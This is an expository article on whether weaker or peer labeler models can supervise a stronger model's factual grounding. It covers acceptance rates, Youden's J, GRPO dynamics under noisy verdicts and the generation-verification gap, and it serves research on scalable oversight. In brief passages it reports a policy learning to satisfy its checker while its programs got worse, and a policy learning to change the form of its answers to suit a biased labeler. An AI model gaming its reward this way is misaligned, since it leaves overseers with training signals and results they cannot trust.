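# Can weaker or peer models supervise a stronger model on factual grounding?

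## Factual grounding, and what it means to exceed a supervisor

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. Vision-language models, which take an image along with a question, sometimes describe objects that are not in the image. Researchers call such a false statement a *hallucination* and say that it lacks *factual grounding*. A statement is grounded when a given source supports it, such as an image, a document or a set of search results. If no source is given, the statement has to match the facts of the world.

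Developers reduce hallucination partly by further training. A judge evaluates the model's statements, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind the judge approves. The judge was originally a person but is now often another model. The model being trained is called the *policy* (the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions), and the model whose judgments supply the training signal is called the *labeler*. It is unsurprising if a policy improves under a far better labeler, but it is not obvious how an equally or less capable labeler could make the policy more reliable than the labeler itself.

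### What a statement has to agree with

A paragraph may contain nine correct statements and one wrong one, so most work in this area judges *claims*, which are single statements that someone can check separately. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) defines a response as hallucinating if at least one of its claims is false according to a chosen reference. Three common cases differ in which reference they use.

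An image caption is factually grounded if the image shows what the caption describes. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) includes a photograph of a living room for which a model wrote a caption mentioning a potted plant on the floor and a dining table, though the room has neither.

When a model works from a supplied document, a claim is grounded if the document supports it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a news article reports that the company TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion and missed the $2.3 billion that analysts expected. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly but adds that TechCorp exceeded expectations. The revenue claim is grounded, and the claim about expectations is a hallucination. Under the usual definition for summaries, even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the article does not support it.

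When a model answers without a source, its answer is correct only if it matches the facts about the world. For example, a model that says from memory that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong, because Jon Fosse won it.

The references can conflict. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. The reply contradicts the passage but is true of the world. A labeler who hasn't been told which reference to use could justify marking it either way.

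A model's reliability also varies by task, which makes it hard to call one model simply "weaker" or "stronger" than another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored models separately on images, documents, search and recall from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on recall (76.4% to 63.2%) but lower on staying within a supplied document (69.0% to 74.2%). The older model would therefore be a weaker labeler for trivia but quite possibly a stronger one for summaries.

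### How verdicts become training

Most methods run through the same loop:

1. The policy writes several responses to one prompt. Generation involves chance, so the responses differ.
2. The labeler scores each response, either as a whole or by going through its claims and counting the ones it rejects.
3. The training program turns the scores into a signal. This may be a *preference pair*, meaning two responses to one prompt with one marked better, or a reward, meaning a number attached to each response.
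4. An update to the policy's internal weights makes the better-scoring responses more probable and the others less so. The loop then usually starts again with fresh responses from the changed policy.

Two algorithms for the last step recur throughout the literature. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one question and reinforces or discourages each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

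Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models on short factual questions with a reward of 1 for an answer the labeler accepts, 0 for one it rejects and 0.5 for "I don't know". Suppose the policy responds to one question four times, and the labeler accepts one answer and rejects two, while the fourth response is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.375. GRPO subtracts that average from each reward, which leaves +0.625 for the accepted answer, −0.375 for each rejected one and +0.125 for "I don't know", and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The accepted answer is reinforced most, and "I don't know" is reinforced slightly because most of the attempted answers were rejected. If all four responses had earned the same reward, the differences would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

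The labeler in this loop only selects among outputs the policy can already produce, so it doesn't need to be able to write them itself. But because training reinforces what the labeler selects, its mistakes are harmful. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false answers.

### Where the feedback comes from

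Early work on images relied on corrections written by people, which are good data but expensive to collect. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators rewrite the hallucinated segments in a model's responses to about 1,400 prompts. The corrected responses averaged 64 words, with between two and three corrected segments in each. Invented or mistaken objects made up 41% of the corrections, and wrong positions and numbers made up most of the rest.

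The cheaper method was to have a stronger model judge the responses. In *Silkie*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) collected responses to about 80,000 instructions from a pool of 12 vision-language models. GPT-4V, a proprietary OpenAI model and the best in the pool, rated each response from 1 to 5 on three criteria, including faithfulness to the image. The researchers converted the ratings into preference pairs and used DPO to train Qwen-VL-Chat, a smaller open model, on them. Because GPT-4V also wrote some of the responses, the trained model learned from its text as well as its ratings. In a later comparison in *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), human annotators found hallucinations in 61.0% of Qwen-VL-Chat's responses, 54.1% of the trained model's and 45.9% of GPT-4V's, so the trained model improved but still hallucinated more often than its supervisor.

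In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues object to this approach because copying a better model's judgments closes a gap to that model, and a developer who already has the best model has no such gap to close. Success with a superior labeler also doesn't show how to get good judgments from a comparable one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) extend the concern to human supervisors. They expect future models to produce work that people cannot reliably evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code, which would make every human a weak supervisor.

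Using a comparable model as the judge does not by itself make supervision reliable. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests in which copies of a model picked the better of two answers, one from the plain model and one from the same model with added learning machinery. Their choices matched the correct answers 48% of the time. The tests covered only one task and one way of asking, but they show that a peer judge can do no better than chance.

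Feedback can come from four kinds of source. A *superior* is clearly more capable than the policy at the task, as GPT-4V was for Qwen-VL-Chat. A *peer* is a different model of about the same ability. In *self*-feedback, the labeler is a copy of the policy, or the signal comes from how much the policy's answers agree with one another. A *weaker* labeler is less capable than the policy. For example, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Yue and Vance compared three of these sources. Their policies had 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and the labelers included the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters, and a majority vote over the policy's samples.

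The distinction between a peer and a stronger supervisor is loose in practice. *RLAIF-V* treats the labeler for its smaller policy as a peer, although the labeler had 34 billion parameters and the policy had 7 billion. Before training, the policy hallucinated objects in 54.5% of its detailed image descriptions and the labeler in 12.6%, so the labeler was the stronger model on that measure.

### Three ways to exceed a labeler

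"The student beat its teacher" can mean at least three things. The policy may have higher *writing reliability* than the labeler, meaning that its own free responses are true more often. It may have higher *checking reliability*, meaning that it is better at telling true claims from false ones, whoever wrote them. Or it may be more accurate than the particular labels it learned from.

A policy can make its descriptions more truthful by leaving out the details it most often gets wrong, without getting any better at judging other people's claims about those details. After training, the 7-billion-parameter policy in *RLAIF-V* hallucinated objects in 10.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.6% for its labeler. It was still worse than the labeler at checking claims, answering 76.8% of a set of yes-or-no questions about images correctly, compared with the labeler's 81.4%.

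In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weak model's answers becomes more accurate than those answers, so the relevant comparison is between the policy and its labels. If the labels are the labeler's ordinary answers and the policy performs the same yes-or-no task, being more accurate than the labels is the same as being more accurate than the labeler as a checker. The two comparisons differ when the labels took more work to produce than a single answer.

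In the self-feedback runs of Yue and Vance, the training signal came from a vote over many samples of the untrained model. One model trained this way improved from 65.3 to 71.2 on PopQA questions, on a scale where a correct answer earns 100 and "I don't know" earns 50. But across all pairings of model and dataset, the trained models scored on average 1.4 points below a rule that samples the untrained model 32 times and abstains where the samples agree least. Training gave the models most of the benefit of the vote in a single answer, which made them better than the untrained model but no better than the vote itself.

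So the same policy, from the same training run, may exceed its labeler in one sense but not in another.

### Acceptance rates and J

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose a policy's responses contain 100 claims, 60 of them true, and a labeler sorts them as follows.

| | Labeler accepts | Labeler rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| False claims | 12 | 28 | 40 |
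| All claims | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The *true acceptance rate* is the share of true claims that the labeler accepts, 48 out of 60, or 0.80. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of false claims that it accepts, 12 out of 40, or 0.30. Subtracting the second from the first gives Youden's index, J:

J = true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50

If each accepted claim earns a reward of 1 and each rejected claim earns 0, a true claim earns 0.80 on average and a false one 0.30. J is the difference between these averages. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 when the verdicts carry no information, and negative when the labeler accepts false claims more readily than true ones (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026, *Rate or Fate?*).

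The labeler in the table is right about 76 claims out of 100, but accuracy depends on the mix of true and false claims. If 90 of the 100 had been true, a labeler that accepts every claim would have scored 90%, even though its J is 0 and a policy can learn nothing from its verdicts. A better policy makes a larger share of true claims, so accuracy overstates the usefulness of such a labeler more as the policy improves.

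Real labelers have J values similar to the one in the table. Among the results Gupta and Joshi collected, a language model checking answers to competition mathematics accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses in a different test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.59. It helps to consider both error rates alongside J, because these two values are close even though the first model more often accepted incorrect answers and the second far more often rejected correct ones.

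A labeler's J is also not fixed, because its rates are measured on a particular set of claims, and training changes the claims. In one study from the same survey, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's incorrect responses but only 17% of a strong model's. Its false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 when only the model being checked changed.

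## How an unreliable judge can still improve a better model

A judge can be wrong more often than the model it supervises and still make the model's statements more reliable. In the simplest case, a developer filters the model's claims, keeping those the judge accepts and deleting the rest.

### Filtering a policy's claims

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. If the labeler accepts 85% of the true claims and 32% of the false ones, its J is 0.53.

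| | Labeler accepts | Labeler rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 765 | 135 | 900 |
| False claims | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| All claims | 797 | 203 | 1,000 |

The labeler is right about 833 of the 1,000 claims, counting the true ones it accepts and the false ones it rejects. That makes it 83.3% accurate, which is lower than the policy, 90% of whose claims are true. But 765 of the 797 claims it accepts are true (96.0%), so filtering cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%.

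The reason is easier to see in odds. The policy makes 9 true claims for every false one. Keeping only the accepted claims multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two acceptance rates:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (true acceptance rate ÷ false acceptance rate)

Here the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.32, or about 2.7, which raises odds of 9 to 1 to roughly 24 to 1. The policy's own reliability affects only the starting odds. Filtering therefore helps whenever the ratio is above 1, or equivalently when J is above 0, whether or not the labeler is more accurate than the policy.

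A labeler with a positive J may still help very little. Suppose it accepts 83% of false claims instead of 32%, the same rise as in the verifier that faced a stronger model. It now accepts 765 true claims and 83 false ones. J is still positive, at 0.02, but filtering raises the share of true claims only from 90% to 90.2%.

Filtering also removes true claims. In the first version of the example, the labeler removes 68 false claims along with 135 true ones, so about two-thirds of the claims it rejects are true. The true claims it removes may also be the most valuable ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a labeler of factual claims behaves similarly, filtering will mostly delete the obscure but correct details that a more knowledgeable policy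 can supply and the labeler can't confirm.

Two labelers with the same J can differ greatly in how much true content they remove and how many false claims they keep. If a labeler accepts 53% of true claims and no false ones, the remaining text is entirely accurate but is missing nearly half its true content. A labeler that accepts every true claim and 47% of the false ones removes nothing true, but only 95.0% of what remains is correct.

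### From a filter to a training signal

Filtering by the judge's verdicts leaves the policy unchanged, but training on them changes how likely it is to produce each kind of response. Rad and colleagues worked out this effect for GRPO.

For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy's response is bad (false, in the case of grounding), t the labeler's true acceptance rate, and f its false acceptance rate. An accepted response earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0.

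1. The average reward is q = t(1 − p) + fp. Since J = t − f, this equals t − Jp.
2. GRPO subtracts q from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, σ = √(q(1 − q)). The result is the response's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it.
3. A good response earns t on average, so its average advantage is (t − q)/σ = Jp/σ.
4. A bad response earns f on average, so its average advantage is (f − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ.
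5. The gap between good and bad responses is therefore Jp/σ + J(1 − p)/σ = J/σ.

Since σ is positive, the sign of J determines the direction of learning. When J is positive, training moves probability from bad responses to good ones. When J is zero, there is no systematic movement, and when it is negative, training makes the policy worse.

In the filtering example, if each claim is a separate response, q is 0.797 and σ is about 0.40. True claims get an average advantage of +0.13 and false ones −1.19, a gap of 1.32. A perfect labeler would produce a gap of 3.33, so the unreliable labeler's training signal has the same direction but about 40% of the strength. If the unreliable labeler accepts 83% of false claims, the gap shrinks to 0.06.

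Rad and colleagues then describe how p changes over time. With η as the learning rate,

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The last factor is largest when the policy is right half the time and shrinks toward zero as the policy gets close to always right or always wrong. With the example labeler, a policy that is wrong 10% of the time improves about six times more slowly than one that is wrong half the time. A weak labeler may therefore be improving a very good policy so slowly that the gain shows only after a lot of training.

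As long as J stays positive, however, p keeps falling toward zero. Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate", meaning that noise in the verdicts changes how long training takes but not where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 requires about twice as many steps as perfect feedback. In this model, the labeler's accuracy doesn't limit the policy's, because random mistakes cancel out over many verdicts. A labeler that is right 83% of the time could in principle train a policy that is nearly always right.

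### What the derivation assumes

The strongest assumption is that the labeler's errors depend only on whether a response is true, so every false claim has the same chance of being accepted, whatever its subject or wording. Real labelers have particular weaknesses, and the policy may share them or learn to exploit them. A labeler with a positive J overall can have a negative J on a topic where it prefers a popular misconception to the correct answer, and training would then reinforce that misconception.

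The "rate, not fate" result also assumes that nothing holds the policy near its starting point. GRPO typically includes a KL penalty, which penalizes drift from the starting model as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If J is positive, the error rate at that point is lower than at the start but above zero, and more training will not lower it further. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with such a penalty and a fixed training budget in which random errors lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model, although other features of the set-up may account for part of the loss.

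The policy must also give the right answer some of the time already, since otherwise training has nothing correct to reinforce.

Finally, the formula uses the labeler's current error rates. J can shrink as the policy improves, so learning can stall even if the labeler looked good at the start.

### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems and judged whether each program was correct by running unit tests, which automatically check a program's output. They then randomly corrupted these verdicts at chosen rates, independently for each response. They trained the model without a KL penalty, five times in each condition, for 1,410 steps, and measured how many of 594 held-out problems it solved on the first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about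 12.8%.

| J | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining model may have written longer programs that exceeded the length limit and automatically received no reward, which would have lowered the effective J further. The results are less informative about "rate, not fate". The noisier runs had lower scores when training stopped, and 1,410 steps are too few to tell whether they would have caught up.

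In the two conditions with a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections, and Rad and colleagues warn that false acceptances are especially dangerous. Their formula accounts for the difference through σ. For a model that is right about 13% of the time, the gap is 1.56 if the labeler errs only by rejecting correct responses and 0.68 if it errs only by accepting wrong ones. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the order reverses. The gap is then 0.68 if the labeler errs only by rejecting and 1.76 if it errs only by accepting, because the second labeler's rejections are rare and always mark real mistakes. This difference is smaller in groups of eight responses, since most groups contain no rejection. The warning may therefore not apply to a policy that is already mostly truthful, provided that the errors are random.

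Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, varied the pattern of the errors as well as their rate. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it on 90 others by the average share of unit tests its programs passed. The score was 0.487 before training and peaked at 0.900 with correct verdicts. In their main experiment, they inverted every verdict in some groups of responses, each group answering a single problem. Inverting 20% of groups, which corresponds to a J of 0.6, left the late-training score within 1 point of clean training. Inverting 30% lowered it by about 2 points, and inverting 40% or more lowered it substantially. Even the 20% result is considerably uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

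Errors at the same rate did more harm when they were spread across individual responses than when they covered whole groups. With 10% of verdicts wrong, peak scores were about 0.89 when the errors covered whole groups. They fell to 0.864 when Plesner and colleagues inverted all the verdicts on individual responses, and to 0.854 when they inverted single test results. Inverting a whole group exactly reverses its advantages but leaves every other group correctly ranked, whereas scattered errors distort the rankings within many groups. All of these conditions have a J of 0.8, which suggests that J alone doesn't predict how well training will go, although the two conditions with scattered errors had only two runs each.

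Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also inverted rewards for whole questions, using mathematics problems. They reasoned that errors on single responses would merely slow learning, which fits poorly with Plesner and colleagues' later measurements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems using PPO, an older algorithm, without a KL penalty. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% when rewards were inverted for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. At 50%, where J is 0, training failed.

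Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did much worse in the same study. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of questions had inverted rewards. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning ability, since it also gained less from correct rewards.

### How much of the improvement comes from the verdicts

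Another experiment by Lv and colleagues weakens the Qwen result as evidence about labelers. They stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining as the model's reasoning grew too long to finish. Most of the rise from 5% evidently didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

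Some models improve even with random rewards, where J is 0. Gupta and Joshi cite a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated calculations that Qwen could not have memorized, correct rewards produced clear gains, while random rewards produced little or no gain.

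*Mirage or Method?* (2025) puts more weight on how well a model already suits the task. In its experiments, both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B improved under random rewards on tasks they were already good at, but neither improved meaningfully on difficult logic problems. The two explanations are compatible, and under either one, a model's improvement despite bad feedback on a familiar task is weak evidence that it would improve the same way on an unfamiliar one. For factual grounding, a noisy labeler will probably work best when the model being trained already has the relevant knowledge but uses it inconsistently.

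Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematical tasks. None of the experiments described above trained a policy on claims about an image or a document.

The test closest to factual knowledge is a small one in which Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 250 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The model's best score on 198 harder questions rose from 54.0% to 60.0% with correct rewards, and to 60.3% with rewards inverted for 30% of groups. This is encouraging, but each condition was run only once, and a multiple-choice answer is much easier to grade than a paragraph of claims.

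Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests for help, using reward models of different accuracy. An 85%-accurate reward model had only a 4% net advantage over a 75%-accurate one when GPT-4o compared the resulting responses, but a 65%-accurate one led to clearly worse results. These comparisons measured helpfulness, and a response can sound helpful but be false.

### Labelers with errors of their own

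A real model's mistakes follow a pattern, unlike randomly inverted verdicts. Plesner and colleagues therefore replaced the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 labeler, half the size of the policy, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter labeler, it peaked at 0.871 and finished at 0.869.

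The smaller labeler improved a larger policy, even counting the later decline. Some of the gain may have come from a fixed penalty for badly formatted answers, which did not depend on the labeler. During the decline, the rewards from the 4B labeler kept rising while the policy's programs got worse. Random errors would not produce this pattern, but it can appear when a policy learns to satisfy its checker. Plesner and colleagues ran each labeler only once and could not establish the cause.

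In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found a case in which a seemingly informative labeler harmed the model being trained. They first measured how accurately various models could tell whether a response matched a reference answer, using 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses. They then used some of those models as labelers while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, labelers with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before training, and those at 92% or more improved it.

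The labeler with 81.1% accuracy was Qwen3-1.7B, which is smaller than the policy. On a test set that is half correct and half incorrect, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so this labeler's J was about 0.62. That is close to the 0.7 at which Rad and colleagues saw substantial improvement with random errors. Even a fairly large J on a test set is evidently not enough to ensure improvement.

Yan and colleagues blame bias in the rewards. They found that models often rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct formula because it was not simplified. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to change the form of its answers instead of their content. The labeler's 81.1% accuracy was also an average over responses from 22 other models, and it may have been worse at judging the policy's own. Its accuracy was 51.5% on a second set of responses, chosen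 because strong models disagreed about them.

The experiment tested one small policy and a handful of labelers, none between 81% and 92%, so it doesn't establish a general threshold in that range. It also doesn't show that the less accurate labeler would be useless as a filter. Yan and colleagues also had labelers select correct solutions from a fixed collection, then trained another model on the selection. The more accurate labeler again produced the better model, but because the solutions were already written, the model in training couldn't adapt them to the labeler's mistakes.

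All of these labelers had access to the correct answer. When Yan and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 62.1%, and the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, one of the labelers that had improved the policy, fell from 92.0% to 74.4%. None of the 12 models they tested this way, including one with 235 billion parameters, exceeded 80.2%.

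## When checking a fact is easier than stating it

A labeler of factual claims often has no reference answer or source, so it must judge from memory. If it is weaker than the policy, it must also judge some claims it could not have produced itself. Two studies of whether models can do this reached nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things.

### The generation-verification gap

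The usual measure is the *generation-verification gap*, which Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define as the improvement from filtering or reweighting a model's answers by a checker's verdicts:

gap = accuracy after filtering − accuracy before filtering

The checker can be the same model or a different one. If it simply accepts or rejects each answer, the gap follows from J. Let a be the share of answers that are true, t the true acceptance rate, and q the share of all answers that the checker accepts. After filtering, the share of true answers is at/q, so

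gap = at/q − a = a(1 − a)J/q

In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, a was 0.9, J was 0.53 and q was 0.797. The gap is therefore 0.06, the rise from 90% to 96%. Whatever the value of J, the gap is zero when the answers are all true or all false, because there is then no mix of true and false answers for filtering to separate.

Song and colleagues filter the answers to each question separately and then average over questions, which is a stricter test than pooling all the answers. Suppose a policy answers two questions ten times each, and gets nine answers right on question A and one right on question B. A labeler that accepts every answer to A and rejects every answer to B accepts nine of the ten correct answers and one of the ten incorrect ones, for a pooled J of 0.8, even though it can't tell right from wrong answers to either question. Its labels would give GRPO no training signal, since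 all the answers to each question would earn the same reward. The labeler would still be useful for deleting doubtful claims from a long text. It could also teach the policy to say "I don't know" to question B, if that response earned a partial reward.

### Puzzles and trivia

Some problems take much less computation to check than to solve. Checking a completed Sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and block, whereas solving one can require a long search. But confirming that a certain author wrote a certain book appears to require the same knowledge as naming the author, so Song and colleagues expected little or no gap between checking and answering factual questions.

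The test used 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect". The probability it gave to "Correct" was the answer's score. The filter kept either the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question or every answer that scored at least 0.8.

| Qwen-2 model | Correct before filtering | Gap, top fifth kept (points) | Gap, scores of 0.8 or more kept (points) |
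|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6.5% | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.79 | −0.05 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The gap was between −2.3 and 0.8 points across all 21 models tested, which came from six model families. The same one-word check, combined with a top-fifth filter, improved Qwen-2 7B by 4.7 points on grade-school mathematics.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training in following instructions, and a one-word verdict is a crude check. One-word verdicts were erratic on the mathematics problems, where they lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, whereas a check with written reasoning raised it by 1.8. They didn't try written reasoning on Natural Questions, so their result may understate what these models could recognize.

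Later evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and had each checker reason before giving its verdict. Checking helped more on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge.

A model may also fail to benefit from checking its own answers even when the check is simple. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% and gained 17.0 points from filtering its own solutions. The 7B model solved 2.1% and gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't check its solutions reliably.

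### Using a different checker, and repeating the process

Song and colleagues also had models check one another's mathematics. With the generator fixed, the gap grew as the checker became more capable, but with the checker fixed, it shrank as the generator improved, because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. A smaller model could sometimes improve a larger one, but a positive gap was not guaranteed.

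A checker's similarity to the generator matters as well as its capability. Lu and colleagues found that, averaged over all their tasks, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checkers in other model families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, possibly because they already check themselves while solving. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. A peer from another family is therefore likely to be a more useful labeler than a copy of the policy.

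Repeated rounds of checking and training soon stop helping. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters train on the mathematics answers they had accepted, then generate and check new answers. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. The 7B model became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many attempts, probably because it kept generating wrong answers that it also accepted.

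Variety fell when the 72B model checked the 7B model's work, but not when the researchers filtered with the true answers. On some questions, the 7B model settled on a wrong answer that the 72B model accepted. The "rate, not fate" result does not cover these cases because it requires J to stay positive.

### Learning invented facts

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) argues that checking a fact can be easier than stating it for a reason unrelated to computation. People often recognize a name they couldn't recall. Language models may be similar, because checking an answer takes only a yes-or-no decision, while stating it means choosing each part from many thousands of words and word fragments.

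Real facts are hard to use for testing this because researchers rarely know how often a particular fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented 150 facts, such as a drug called Hoibalbali that cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained two models from each of four families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on these sentences, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion. The training text contained only statements. At each stage, the researchers tested whether the models could state the answers, accept correct claims and reject incorrect ones.

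All eight models learned to check the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model checked the facts with accuracy well above chance but stated almost none of them. More training usually closed the gap, although the smaller Phi model still had one at the end.

When the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences, the models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and leveled off higher, especially in the larger models and those that had trained longer on the facts.

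To update a fact, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence about it to give a new answer, then continued training. The models switched to stating the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. None of the rewritten sentences included a statement that the old answer was wrong, and real news reports often omit this too.

These experiments show that the order of learning occurs in more than one model family, but they probably make checking look easier than it usually is. Some of the false claims paired an invented drug with a real disease such as malaria, a pairing that is easier to reject than a plausible alternative. The training sentences were also short and explicit, unlike much of the text in which models encounter real facts.

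### Stock prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in much larger models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families, using records from 2002 to 2024. They chose closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, which the web covers heavily; scores of NBA basketball games, which it covers less; and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, which it barely covers. For the false statements, they changed index values by up to 2% and scores by up to 10 points, and replaced two of the five lottery numbers.

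For the oldest and least-covered records, the models could neither state nor check the answer. With somewhat more coverage, they could check it but not reliably state it. With the most coverage, they could do both. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of true ones and 12% of false ones (J = 0.68).

The table gives averages over the three kinds of record, with the models set to low reasoning effort. Any false statement that a model did not reject counts as accepted.

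| Model | Answers stated correctly | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.22 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stated only about a third of the answers correctly but still had a clearly positive J. At the error rates in the table, using it to filter Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers would raise the share of correct answers from 65% to about 77%. Using GPT 5.4 nano instead would lower the share to about 56%. A labeler can therefore be considerably weaker than the policy and still help, but not arbitrarily weak.

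The estimate for Flash Lite is probably optimistic. The researchers made the false statements by changing numbers at random, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro's real mistakes may be ones that other models also rate as plausible. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of facts. Even the better models were poor at checking lottery numbers.

More reasoning did not remove the gap. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 still stated 45% of the answers correctly. It accepted more true statements (90%) but also slightly more false ones (39%), so its J rose only to 0.51.

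### Why the two studies disagree

Davidson and colleagues suggest that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had already seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough to state them as well as they could recognize them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the best Qwen-2 model answered only 41% of the questions correctly and the smallest 6.5%. The models may have been unable to either state or recognize many of the remaining facts. If so, there were relatively few facts they could recognize but not state, and the average would show little gap.

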